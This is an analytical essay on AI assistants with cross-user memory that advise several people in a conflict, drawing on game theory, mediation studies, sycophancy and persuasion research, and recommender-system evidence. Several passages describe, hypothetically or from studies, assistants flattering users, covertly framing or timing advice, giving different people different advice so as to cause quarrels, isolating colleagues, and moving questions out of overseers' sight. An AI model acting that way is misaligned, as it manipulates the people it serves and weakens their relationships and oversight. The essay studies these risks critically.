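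Selective disclosure is hard to police because a good assistant should withhold a lot. Models leak confidences too often, and the obvious remedy is for them to say less. An assistant might hide Ana's complaint about Ben from him out of discretion, or hide her praise of him so that he stays worried. Ben can't tell which it is doing, because in both cases he sees only that it hasn't mentioned Ana.

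Framing changes how one person looks to another without adding or removing a fact. When Ana complains about Ben, the assistant can reply that it must be hard to depend on someone who misses deadlines, or that two late drafts in a busy month sound unlike him. *AI affirms our own viewpoints and harms willingness to resolve conflict* (Daniel, 2026) reports on a study that found chatbots already lean towards the user's view more than people do. The assistant can frame Ben's behaviour without information from him, but cross-user memory makes the framing more precise. If Ben has mentioned that his father is ill, the assistant has the explanation Ana would find hardest to dismiss. It could hint at the illness or steer her away from asking why the drafts were late.

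Timing matters because people's tempers change from day to day. An assistant that can raise subjects unprompted could bring up the client this Friday, while Ana is angry, or a week later. Any assistant can advise Ben to speak to her now or wait a day. Tactful colleagues also time conversations this way, often to everyone's benefit.

The assistant can also give the partners different advice, such as telling Ana to stand firm about the client and Ben to give way. Each might find the advice sensible. Unlike framing, this works best when the assistant has information from both conversations, because its advice to one depends on what the other will do.

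The assistant can bring in other people. If Ana asks how to handle the client, it might suggest talking to Chloe. Chloe could calm things down, or she could side with Ana and leave Ben outnumbered. In a firm of three, the assistant has few people to suggest. In a company of several hundred, an assistant with notes on everyone's work could affect who meets whom, and a manager would have trouble telling a helpful suggestion from one that gradually isolated somebody.

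Finally, people can start going through the assistant instead of talking to each other. The psychiatrist Murray Bowen, a founder of family therapy, thought that two people under stress tend to draw in a third. The third person may then carry messages between them or become a substitute for speaking directly. Ben, for example, asks the assistant how to approach Ana instead of asking her what is wrong.

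*CHOIR* (2026) offers some evidence from four university research labs that had an assistant in their Slack workspaces for a month. The assistant answered questions about how the lab worked and suggested updates to the lab's documents, which the director could approve. The 21 participants included both students and directors, and lab members asked 107 questions. Students preferred to ask in private, so directors saw less of what their documents failed to explain. The assistant didn't deceive anyone, but its convenience was enough to move some questions out of the directors' sight. Likewise, when Ben asks a model something in private, Ana doesn't hear the question.

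### Advice that both people are right to follow

Giving people different advice may work even when they are not easily led. A result about a game called Chicken, from game theory (the mathematics of decisions that depend on other people's decisions), gives a reason to think so.

Suppose Ana and Ben both want to lead the work for the largest client. Each can hold firm or yield. If both yield, they share the work. If only one holds firm, that partner leads and the other assists. If both hold firm, the client tires of the quarrel and leaves. The table shows what each outcome is worth, with Ana's number first.

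| | Ben yields | Ben holds firm |
|---|---|---|
| Ana yields | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Ana holds firm | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Each partner does best by holding firm if the other yields (7 against 6) and by yielding if the other holds firm (2 against 0). With no way to coordinate, they may each choose at random. Let p be the chance that Ben yields. Ana is indifferent between her two choices when

6p + 2(1 − p) = 7p

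which gives p = 2/3. The same holds for Ben. If each yields two thirds of the time, neither can do better by changing, and each gets 7 × 2/3, or about 4.67 on average. They lose the client one time in nine.

Suppose two people each ask the assistant privately what to do. In 1974 the mathematician Robert Aumann introduced the correlated equilibrium to describe such cases. An adviser picks a pair of recommendations at random, using fixed odds that both people know, and tells each person only their own recommendation. The advice is stable if neither person would gain by ignoring it while the other follows it.

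For instance, the assistant might pick at random, with equal odds, among the three outcomes that keep the client. If it tells Ana to hold firm, she can infer that it has told Ben to yield, so she gets 7 by obeying and 6 by disobeying. If it tells her to yield, it is equally likely to have told Ben to yield or to hold firm. Obeying then gives her an average of (6 + 2)/2 = 4, and disobeying gives her (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5. She should obey either way, and so should Ben. If both obey, they never lose the client, and each averages (7 + 2 + 6)/3 = 5.

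The assistant can do better for both by telling them both to yield more often, but only up to a point. If it tells both to yield half of the time, and tells each to hold firm alone a quarter of the time, each averages 5.25. When Ana is told to yield, Ben will yield with probability 2/3, so she expects the same payoff whether she obeys or holds firm. If the assistant told both to yield any more often, at least one of them would gain by disobeying. So 5.25 is the highest average each can get from stable advice that treats them equally.

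But the assistant could also tell Ana to hold firm and Ben to yield every time. Ana would get 7 and Ben would get 2, and neither would have a reason to disobey, because Ben would get nothing if he held firm too.

An assistant rewarded for quarrels could go further. It could tell only Ana to hold firm 40% of the time, only Ben 40% of the time, and both of them the remaining 20%. When Ana hears "hold firm", Ben will yield two times in three, so she again gets 4.67 whether she obeys or not. When she hears "yield", Ben will hold firm, so yielding gives her 2 instead of 0. Neither partner gains by disobeying, but they now lose the client one time in five and average 3.6 each, less than they would get with no adviser.

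| What the assistant recommends | Ana's average | Ben's average | How often they lose the client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; each chooses at random | 4.67 | 4.67 | 11% |
| The three outcomes that keep the client, equally often | 5 | 5 | Never |
| Both yield half of the time; each holds firm alone a quarter of the time | 5.25 | 5.25 | Never |
| Ana always holds firm and Ben always yields | 7 | 2 | Never |
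| Each holds firm alone 40% of the time; both hold firm 20% of the time | 3.6 | 3.6 | 20% |

In every row with advice, each partner is right to follow it as long as the other does. Who gains depends on the assistant's aim. Among the stable schemes that never lose the client, the partners' combined result varies only between 9 and 10.5, but Ana's own result can be anywhere from 2 to 7. An adviser can therefore move much more value between the partners than it can create. Ben can follow the advice willingly, and even check that disobeying it would make things worse, without learning anything about whether the assistant is on his side.

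Real assistants don't pick recommendations at random with probabilities that their users know, and real quarrels seldom have exact payoffs. The assistant may also have facts that neither partner has. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris extended Aumann's idea to such situations. Their Bayes correlated equilibrium describes all the outcomes an adviser could bring about by choosing what each person learns, a choice economists call information design.

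Suppose Chloe has told the assistant that the client would stay even if the partners fought, so both holding firm is worth 3 to each partner instead of 0. If the assistant tells only Ana, she should hold firm whatever Ben does, because she gets 7 rather than 6 if he gives way and 3 rather than 2 if he holds firm. Ben still believes that a fight would lose the client, so he gives way once she makes her position clear. A true statement to Ana alone therefore leaves her with 7 and Ben with 2. If the assistant tells both partners, both hold firm and get 3 each. That would be fairer to Ben, but it would leave both partners worse off than if they had shared the work without knowing.

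### Mediation that hears both sides

An adviser who hears both sides can also do a lot of good. Professional mediators often meet each party privately, in a meeting called a caucus, before they propose a settlement. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe an AI system they built that works this way. They tested the system, called the Habermas Machine, in experiments with 5,734 people in Britain.

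Typically, five people each spent a few minutes privately writing their opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many statements for the group. A second model predicted how each person would rank the drafts, and the system used those rankings to hold a simulated election among the drafts. The participants then ranked the best drafts themselves and wrote private criticisms of the winner. The system used the criticisms to revise the statement, and the group ranked the new versions.

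In a comparison with human mediators, participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The human mediators were other participants who had some training and were promised a bonus, so the result is weak evidence about professionals. Tessler and colleagues also found that groups in the main experiments became less divided. The gap between the percentage of a group on one side of a question and the percentage on the other grew by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%. People who only read and rated one another's opinions, without a mediator, did not move closer together.

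The machine gave minority opinions at least as much weight as their share of the group. In groups that disagreed, minorities made up 29% of members, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. Even so, participants moved towards the majority view more often than towards the minority one.

The Habermas Machine receives each participant's views in private, and participants don't see each other's. The same kind of access would let Ana's assistant set people against each other. But the Habermas Machine gives everyone the same statements, everyone can object to them, and the group votes on the result. Participants also knew that an algorithm wrote the statements, and it was designed to find wording they would all endorse. Ana and Ben have none of these protections when they ask a general assistant for advice on different days.

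Private mediation also has drawbacks. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, a follow-up essay on the Habermas Machine, warns that people who never talk directly may not build trust or empathy. Two partners who have to work together on Monday need both much more than five strangers who discuss the voting age for an hour. The essay also says that one-to-one coaching has a higher risk of manipulation because it builds rapport.

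Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, tested mediation in a dispute closer to a quarrel. Participants played an online seller whose customer wanted a refund for a basketball jersey, and the two had already posted negative reviews of each other. Each of the 164 sellers had an AI mediator, a human mediator or none. Both kinds of mediator could see how much each side cared about the refund, the reviews and an apology.

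Sellers' negative emotion, which another language model scored from 0 to 1, fell from 0.24 to 0.18 after the AI mediator's messages. The human mediators had no significant effect on it. The AI suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities, and the humans did so at 7% of theirs. When the two sides cared about different things, the disputes the AI mediated tended to end with a better combined result than those the humans mediated, though the evidence for this was borderline.

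The AI mediator did not clearly produce more agreements. Disputes ended with someone walking away 47% of the time with the AI mediator, 54% with none and 58% with a human, and chance could easily explain the differences. The human mediators were again amateurs. The customer was always GPT-4o, so the experiment doesn't show how two angry people would respond. Hale and Gratch note that a mediator who suggests solutions does more than help people communicate. Whoever picks the trade-off also picks who gives up what, as in the game of Chicken. In this experiment, though, both sides read the same message and could reject it.

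A mediator that has heard only one person can't find a trade-off that depends on what the other wants. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) describes a more limited task, in which 38 students prepared for a simulated conflict with a roommate by talking to an AI or human mediator for eight to ten minutes. The study mainly measured the students' own ratings, such as how ready they felt to understand the roommate. An assistant that kept its memories of Ana and Ben separate could give each of them this kind of help without revealing what the other had confided.

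To go further, the assistant would need their permission to use what they said. *Exploring AI-Supported Disciplinary Mediation in Student Project Teams' Text-Based Communication* (2026), a study that developed designs with students, recommends that people be able to review, change or withhold the AI's version of their private remarks before the group sees it. Ana could then change "Ben misses deadlines" to "I need the drafts two days earlier", which Ben could act on.

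### When influence is manipulation

On Wednesday the assistant might advise Ben to bring Ana a delivery schedule because her complaint is in its context. That could be good advice or manipulation, depending on how manipulation is defined. Carroll and colleagues found that definitions draw on four criteria (incentive, intent, covertness and harm) and that each has problems.

A system has an incentive to change a person if doing so would increase its reward in training, a definition similar to that of Krueger and colleagues. One way to look for this incentive is to draw a causal diagram and check whether a path runs from the system's reply, through the person, to its reward. But a model can also pick up manipulative habits without any incentive, by imitating people in its training text. Carroll and colleagues add that a system with little power over people gains little from trying to change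 them, while one that can influence them easily often has an incentive to do so. If so, cross-user memory can strengthen a model's incentive to influence people as well as its ability to do it.

A system intends an effect, as they use the word, if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective. This doesn't require a mind. One test, close to the comparison Kasirzadeh and Evans propose, is to change the consequences of the behaviour and see whether the behaviour adapts. Researchers disagree about how much planning should count as intent.

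Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues use it to distinguish manipulation from persuasion, which a person knows about and accepts, and from coercion, which a person knows about but doesn't accept. The assistant was keeping a confidence when it didn't tell Ben that Ana's complaint had prompted its advice about the delivery schedule, but that advice would count as manipulation if covertness were the only test. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) also accepts covertness as a useful sign of manipulation but warns against linking the two too closely.

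A more recent definition fits this case better. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) calls it manipulation when an AI system covertly steers a user towards an objective hidden from them. Ben asked for help in talking to Ana. If the assistant used the complaint to give that help, it hid a fact from him but not its aim. If it used the complaint to keep them both dependent on it, it hid its aim too. The definition is hard to apply because the advice could be identical in both cases, so nobody could tell the aim from the reply.

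Harm is the hardest criterion to apply. Under one definition that Carroll and colleagues discuss, an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. The comparison is easy in Chicken, where the assistant that always favours Ana leaves Ben with 2 instead of the 4.67 he would have averaged without advice. In a real firm, somebody would have to estimate how Friday's meeting would have gone without the advice, and decide whether a partnership that broke up after a frank argument was worse than one that lasted because of half-truths. They would also have to consider both people, since advice that is good for Ben may leave Ana worse off.

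People can also consent to influence. Carroll and colleagues mention a user who asks a recommender system to get them to learn more mathematics. Ana, Ben and Chloe could agree that the assistant should nudge them towards patience with one another. They wouldn't notice every nudge, but they would have chosen their purpose. Neither Ana nor the firm's administrator can give that consent on Ben's behalf.

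### What limits this power

Users can check the assistant's influence by comparing what it told them. If Ana mentions that the assistant told her to hold firm about the client, and Ben says it told him to give way, they will notice the contradiction. The founder of Continua has observed that friends already share what their chatbots tell them. This check works best on contradictory advice. It is weaker against framing, because each user hears a plausible description, and weakest against omission, because neither can bring up something the assistant never mentioned. Users are also least likely to compare advice when they have stopped speaking to each other.

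The assistant's advice also has to remain credible. In Chicken, Ana should hold firm only if she thinks Ben will yield at least two thirds of the time. If Ben begins to suspect that the assistant favours her, and ignores its advice so often that he yields less than that, holding firm is no longer good advice for Ana. She will presumably notice after losing a client or two. An assistant that openly favoured one partner could therefore lose its influence quickly, while one that leaned slightly towards Ana might keep it for years.

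Ben can also ask an assistant that has no record of Ana's complaint, made by a company with no stake in how often the partners use their shared workspace. This is a useful check on the first assistant's framing. But the second assistant gets only Ben's side and may agree with him too readily. It may also run on the same underlying model and have the same tendencies.

Leaving is easier for a consumer than for an employee whose firm has put its calendar, files and messages into one system. But leaving may not help much if only one person does it. Under the scheme that produces the most quarrels, Ana averages 3.6 if she follows the advice, and she can't average more by ignoring it while Ben still follows his. The partners gain only if both stop following the advice, and Ana would have to persuade Ben of that during a quarrel.

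Ana and Ben could also settle this without an adviser. If both promise to yield, they share the client and get 6 each, which is more than any stable private advice can give them both. In a single round, neither could rely on the promise, because each could gain by breaking it. But they expect to work together next year, so anyone who broke the promise would still have to face the other. How far they can rely on that depends on how much they still trust each other, which a shared assistant could already have affected.

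## Evidence that AI advice changes how people treat each other

A conversation with an AI system can change what people intend to do about a quarrel, at least for a few minutes afterward. Researchers have tested this on thousands of people, but nearly always with an assistant that was given only one side of the story.

### Advice that takes the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often models side with the user. They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. In every case the forum had blamed the writer. On average, 11 models in use in 2025 took the writer's side 51% of the time.

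They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined they had written one of four such posts, and read a reply that either defended them or agreed with the forum. In the third, participants discussed a dispute from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. Everyone then rated how right they had been, and how much they agreed that they should apologise, do something to make things better and change something about themselves. The last three ratings together measured willingness to repair the conflict. The table compares people who got flattering advice with people who got critical advice.

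| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or a neutral tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, with the reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Real dispute, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

The effect was smallest in the most realistic experiment, where the 10% fall was about half a point on a seven-point scale. Participants were also rating their intentions, and nobody checked whether they later apologised. The closest measure of behaviour comes from the imagined disputes, where participants wrote a message to the other person. In those messages, 75% apologised or admitted fault after critical advice, compared with 50% after flattering advice.

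Flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's perspective, which may be part of the reason. If the assistant answers Ana's complaint without mentioning why Ben might have been late, she has one less prompt to ask him.

Participants still preferred the flattering advice, rating it 9 to 15% higher in quality and saying they were 13% more likely to come back for more. They also often described the flattering models as "objective" or "fair". Telling people that a reply came from an AI lowered their opinion of it but didn't weaken its effect on how willing they were to make up. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a follow-up that recruited 2,800 people and tested blunter warnings, including a banner about the social harms of flattery. Those labels also changed what people thought of the chatbot,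 but not how right they felt or how willing they were to make up.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), however, participants rated a very flattering assistant higher for respect than an objective one (4.47 versus 3.66 out of 5), but exchanged about as many messages with each. A developer that trains on ratings would therefore have a clearer reason to make its assistant flattering than one that goes by message counts.

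The percentages make flattery's share of the effect on repair look more certain than it is, because the experiments had no neutral condition. In the live chat, one version of the model was told to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other was told to treat them as the opposite (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, preprint of the same paper). The gap between the groups might come from the second version talking people into apologising. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because people often took neutral replies as approval.

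*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,099 people used either a flattering or a neutral AI to think through conflicts. After one conversation, people who used the flattering AI did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than people who used the neutral one. Blame and willingness to apologise are different measures, so the results don't contradict each other. But they suggest that Ana's view of Ben might depend less on whether her assistant flatters her than on whether it ever tells her she is wrong.

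Developers can also reduce this behaviour. Anthropic reports that an automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic then created training data on relationship guidance, and says Claude Opus 4.7 had half the sycophancy rate of Opus 4.6 on that subject. Cheng and colleagues tested their models between March and August 2025, before this change, so the 51% figure may be too high for the best current assistants.

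### Several weeks of flattery

Ibrahim and colleagues were mainly interested in users' other relationships. In one experiment, 592 people discussed a personal problem with a flattering or a neutral AI, then imagined taking the same problem to a friend, relative or partner. Those who had used the flattering AI expected to need slightly more effort to make that person understand (a difference of 0.18 standard deviations) and felt slightly more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (0.26).

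In a longer experiment, 1,364 people either used no AI or had 12 conversations over three weeks with a flattering, neutral or challenging AI. By the end, users of the flattering AI rated their satisfaction with their social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral one. They spent as much time with other people as before and felt no less understood by them. However, they felt almost as well understood by the AI as by people, with a gap of 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 points for users of the neutral AI.

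This influence would make Ana slightly less satisfied with people in general, rather than turn her against Ben, because explaining herself to them takes work that the assistant has spared her. The effect may be smaller in ordinary use, since Ibrahim and colleagues chose topics where approval could do harm, such as ending a friendship. But their chatbots kept no memory between conversations. A model that remembered Ana's earlier complaints might make her feel even better understood, although they did not test this.

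### What users and former partners report

In *From Content to Strategy*, Wan and Hwang (2026) interviewed 26 users aged 19 to 30, most of them Chinese, who had asked AI how to handle other people. About half saw little or no effect on their relationships, and the rest thought AI had helped.

One interview participant, given the pseudonym Coco, had lost all her money to a scam and felt blamed by her parents' reaction when she told them. A chatbot suggested that they were probably worried about her. She went back and explained how she had felt, they were understanding, and she has confided in them more since. Several participants said they went to AI because their friends always took their side. This is nearly the opposite of what Cheng and colleagues found, and the interviews can't show which is right, because people who received flattering responses in the experiments also thought those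 responses were impartial.

The participants had all chosen to use AI in this way, and Wan and Hwang didn't speak to the parents, partners and friends on the other side of these relationships. A few participants did worry that the advice emphasized avoiding conflict so much that it hid deeper problems.

Participants who thought AI had improved their relationships tended to use it less afterwards, either because they had learned to manage alone or because they were wary of relying on it. Those who saw little effect were more likely to keep using it. If this is common, a company that measures success by visits may count its most helpful advice as a failure.

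For *ChatGPT Is Blowing Up Marriages*, a 2025 article on the news site Futurism, Harrison Dupré spoke to more than a dozen people who said that chatbots had played a key part in their break-ups. In a recording she obtained, a woman is driving with her wife beside her and their two young children in the back, and asks ChatGPT's voice mode leading questions about their marriage. Her wife had asked not to argue in front of the children, and ChatGPT, at full volume, described this as "avoidance through boundaries".

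The recordings and chat logs are good evidence that such conversations happen, but they can't show that the conversations ended the marriages. Harrison Dupré talked to people who already blamed a chatbot, so she would have missed couples whom AI had helped or not affected. Nearly all of her sources were divorcing, often with a custody dispute, and she mostly heard one side. Some people may also have turned to a chatbot for advice because their marriage was already failing. She acknowledges that some of the relationships may have been bad and the advice to leave them sound.

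### Open and hidden persuasion

In the studies discussed so far, the AI mostly agreed with its user. Persuasion experiments test whether an AI can get people to take positions they did not want to take.

AI can persuade people better than experts can, at least by text. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and people argued with strangers about British policy questions. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did. In another test, people could give some of a real £1 bonus to charity. They gave about 7 pence more after talking to a professional fundraiser than after an unrelated chat, and about 21 pence more after talking to AI.

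The advantage seems to come from volume. AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. Among people the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later, AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

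These participants had agreed to hear an argument, but *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested arguments hidden in everyday chatbot use. In the study, 3,160 American voters used a purpose-built chatbot for ordinary tasks. After four weeks, one group's chatbot began to argue against the user's own view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It argued briefly, at most once in a conversation, and only when the subject was relevant. Eight weeks of this moved support by about 1 percentage point, which is too little to distinguish from zero. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for the eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved support by 21 points.

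This is partly because the chatbot had few chances to persuade people. It brought up basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users never encountered the topic, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics for everyone. But users who did encounter it changed their views little. Those whose habits gave the chatbot the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. Weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect grew over time.

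Users also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them than the control group did. They were less willing than the control group to keep using it after the study, although both groups had used it equally during the study.

Suppose the partners' assistant slipped a doubt about Ben into its conversations with Ana whenever one fit. On this evidence, two months of such remarks would change her opinion of him very little and might make her trust the assistant less.

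### Why a colleague is different from a policy

That inference is shakier than it looks, because an opinion about basic income differs from an opinion about Ben in several ways.

Ana brings Ben up herself. Conversations about relationships are rare overall. According to the University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice*, about 6% of the Claude conversations that Anthropic examined sought personal guidance, and 12% of those concerned relationships, or about 0.7% of the total. But someone in the middle of a quarrel may talk about little else, and an assistant that plans a firm's work constantly has reason to mention the people who do it.

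A smaller test by Velez and colleagues is a better guide to such conversations. Before the main experiment, they paid users to discuss social media with the chatbot. For some users, the chatbot was more positive about social media than the evidence warranted. This moved their opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and the effect was 0.10 three weeks later. By comparison, the hidden arguments about basic income moved opinions by 0.034, and the open conversation moved them by 0.36. A slanted answer to a question Ana asks could therefore shift her opinion several times as much as a remark made in a conversation about something else.

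Velez and colleagues' chatbot also argued against what each user believed. An assistant that takes Ana's side pushes her the way she is already leaning, so she has less reason to resist and may be less likely to notice its influence. The people who called flattering models "fair" evidently didn't notice it.

Other differences make Ana harder to influence. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it, whereas Ana has worked with Ben for years and will see him tomorrow. An AI that persuades by presenting many facts also has fewer to present about Ben than about economic policy. But cross-user memory would give it more facts about Ben, such as what Chloe has said about his work, and Ana might have no other source for some of them.

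In a quarrel, it also matters less whether the AI's influence fades. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, the effect was about 0.10 standard deviations among people who had a chance for the subject to come up in the day before the final survey, and 0.06 among those who had one in the week before. They warn that these groups were not random, but the pattern fits an influence that wears off within days. A voter can forget an argument before the election, but if Ana is annoyed on Friday and takes the client away from Ben, he will remember it long after her annoyance has passed.

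### When the same model advises both people

In all of these experiments, the AI advised one person and the researchers measured that person. Hale and Gratch had a mediator read both sides of a dispute, but one side was an AI. *ASIDE* (2026) describes a study of ten couples in which partners separately corrected an AI's guesses about what each had felt during a past quarrel, then saw both accounts together. This is a rare case of one system working with both people, though it did so openly and after the quarrel.

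Many couples and colleagues probably consult AI about each other already. Thirteen of the 20 people in the *ASIDE* study had used AI after a conflict, although most were young and the study recruited them through university contacts. Partners or colleagues who use different products may still get the same kind of advice.

Cheng and colleagues' result on repair is the finding most likely to change, because a quarrel can end when either person apologises. Suppose Ana and Ben each decide independently whether to apologise, at the rates found in the study's letters. After critical advice, each doesn't apologise 25% of the time, so neither apologises in about 6% of quarrels. After flattering advice, each doesn't apologise 50% of the time, so neither apologises in 25% of quarrels. Flattery therefore doubles the chance that a given person won't apologise, but quadruples the chance that neither will.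 The true figures would differ, since one apology often prompts another, and the letter writers were imagining disputes in which they were clearly at fault.

People also respond to how others treat them. Let *a* be how much colder than usual Ana is towards Ben, and *b* how much colder he is towards her. Suppose each of them returns a fraction *r* of the other's coldness, and that advice adds *s* to Ana's and *t* to Ben's:

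a = s + r b

b = t + r a

Solving these gives a = (s + r t) / (1 − r²) and b = (t + r s) / (1 − r²). The table uses an invented value, *r* = 0.5, and sets the direct effect of the advice on one person to 1.

| Advice | Ana's coldness | Ben's coldness |
|---|---|---|
| Makes Ana colder; Ben gets none | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| Makes both colder | 2 | 2 |
| Makes Ana colder and Ben warmer | 0.67 | −0.67 |

An experiment on Ana alone would record a change of 1. The total for the pair is 2 if only she gets advice and 4 if both do. The effect of advice that makes them both warmer multiplies in the same way. Nobody has measured *r* for people following AI advice. The total for two advised people, 2 / (1 − r), rises steeply as *r* approaches 1, but at more ordinary values the multiplication is modest. Four times the effect of the hidden arguments about basic income is 0.14 standard deviations, still well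 below the effect of one open conversation.

A model that advises both people can also influence Ana through Ben. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that their persuaders were strangers, and that messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective. If the assistant suggests to Ben what to say about the client, Ana hears the argument from a longtime partner, with no sign that an AI contributed to it. The rarity of openings limited Velez and colleagues' chatbot but would be much less of an obstacle here.

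The same access could make good advice better. Coco's chatbot had to guess that her parents were worried, and it could have guessed wrong. If it had also talked to her parents, they might have told it how they felt, and with their permission it could have passed that on to Coco.

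## What feeds and friend suggestions have done to ties between users

Assistants that advise both sides of a quarrel are new, but recommender systems have long used data from all their users to choose which posts, products or people each one sees. If people who read Ben's posts also tend to read Chloe's, the system may show Ana a post by Chloe after she reads one by Ben. Many users of a social network know each other, so recommender systems provide the closest large-scale evidence of how cross-user learning affects relationships.

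Much of that evidence concerns opinions rather than ties, which are connections between two people, such as friendships or working contacts. A system can put Ana in touch with someone who offers her a job without changing her opinions, or change her view of immigration without affecting how she treats Ben. Researchers have also measured hostility between groups, usually the supporters of rival political parties. Hostility is closer to a relationship than a policy opinion is, but most members of those groups will never meet each other.

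### Who meets whom

Social networks suggest new contacts under names such as "People You May Know". Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2023) note in *Delayed and Indirect Impacts of Link Recommendations* that, according to some reports, these suggestions are responsible for over half of all links.

The largest experiment on such suggestions took place on LinkedIn. Its system combines predictions of whether a member will send an invitation, whether the other person will accept it, and how much the two will then interact. Between 2015 and 2019, LinkedIn randomly gave members different versions of the system. Some versions suggested more people who shared many contacts with the member, and others suggested more people who shared fewer. Two waves of experiments covered over 20 million members, who made about 2 billion new connections and started 600,000 new jobs.

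The experiments tested an idea that the sociologist Mark Granovetter published in 1973. He argued that weak ties, such as acquaintances, help people find jobs because they bring news that close friends don't have. LinkedIn's researchers and their academic colleagues measured the strength of a tie between members i and j partly by their shared contacts:

strength(i,j) = M / (D(i) + D(j) − M − 2)

M is the number of contacts the two people share, and D(i) and D(j) are the numbers each has. If Chloe has 150 contacts, a designer at another firm has 100, and they share 10, the strength is 10/238, or about 0.04. The researchers counted a tie as having passed on a job if one person joined the other's company at least a year after the other started there, and the two had been connected for at least a year by then.

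In observational data, strong ties appeared to lead to more jobs, but in the randomised comparison weak ties led to more. The chance that a new connection led to a job rose with the number of shared contacts up to about ten, then fell. Connections who exchanged the fewest messages helped the most. In a separate analysis of job applications, weak ties led to more applications in industries that rely heavily on software, and strong ties led to more in other industries.

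A change in a ranking formula therefore affected people's working lives by changing whom they met. The researchers found no considerable effect on members' posts, comments or private messages. Existing relationships may have continued much as before, although counting messages cannot show whether people became kinder or ruder to each other.

An assistant in a large company could have a similar effect. If it sends every question about contracts to the same lawyer, that lawyer will become better known than her colleagues, even though the assistant has said nothing against them. In *Link recommendations*, Ferrara, Karimi and colleagues (2022) simulated networks of 1,000 people and found that four of the five suggestion methods they tested favoured people who already had many followers. Some also made a minority group less visible, especially when members of both groups preferred to link to the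 other group rather than their own.

Accepting a friend suggestion doesn't always lead to much of a relationship. Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on IBM's internal social network, in which staff were most likely to accept suggestions of friends of friends but were then least active with those connections. A company that measured only acceptance would have chosen to suggest friends of friends, even though this method produced the least active ties.

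### How suggestions could split a network

LinkedIn's experiments tracked job moves and could not show how a whole network would develop under a different system. Researchers have used simulations to study that.

In *Link recommendation algorithms and dynamics of polarization in online social networks*, Santos, Lelkes and Levin (2021) found that a network can divide into opposing camps even if nobody is trying to avoid disagreement. Their simulated system was more likely to suggest people who shared many friends with the user. This produced close-knit groups whose opinions drifted apart because members seldom heard from anyone outside. When some simulated users moved towards outsiders' views and others moved away from them, suggesting people with few friends in common made opinions more moderate.

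Real systems also use shared interests. Dantas Franco, Couto and colleagues (2026), in *Combining opinion and structural similarity in link recommendations to counter extreme polarization*, studied both together. In their model, the chance that the system suggests person j to person i is

P(i,j) = ρ H(i,j) + (1 − ρ) S(i,j)

where H depends on how close their opinions are, S depends on how many friends they share, and ρ sets the balance. Apart from a small amount of noise, S is proportional to the number of shared friends raised to a power η. Suppose one candidate shares eight friends with Ana and another shares one. With η = 0.5, the system is about 2.8 times as likely to suggest the first, but with η = 3, it is 512 times as likely. A second power, β, does the same for closeness of opinion.

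Everyone accepts one suggestion per round and drops an existing contact at random. Then everyone updates their opinion x:

new x = 0.99x + 0.1 × average of tanh(0.3y) over their contacts

Here y is a contact's opinion, and tanh is an S-shaped function that stays between −1 and 1, so even a contact with an extreme opinion has limited influence. The 0.99 makes a person's opinion fade slowly towards 0 if nobody mentions the subject.

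With these numbers, closed groups become extreme. If everyone in a group has the same opinion x, that opinion stops changing when x = 10 tanh(0.3x). This happens at 0, where the balance is unstable, and at about 9.95 and −9.95, close to the limits of 10 and −10. But a person with equal numbers of contacts at the two extremes feels no net pull and drifts back towards 0. With fixed or random links, a connected network in this model ends up with one shared opinion, so any lasting division comes from the suggestions.

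Dantas Franco and colleagues found that friend suggestions divided the network if they relied strongly enough on either similar opinions or shared friends. Suggestions based mainly on opinion produced two groups of about the same size with no links between them. Those based mainly on shared friends produced one large group and many small ones that disagreed with it. *How Recommendation Algorithms Shape Social Networks* (2026), which used a different model of opinions, also found that friend-of-a-friend links broke networks into many pieces.

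Combining similar opinions with shared friends worked better. When the system relied strongly on similar opinions, adding a weak preference for shared friends (η below 1) kept the network connected, and people with different and fairly moderate opinions stayed in contact. Results were best when opinion had between half and three quarters of the weight.

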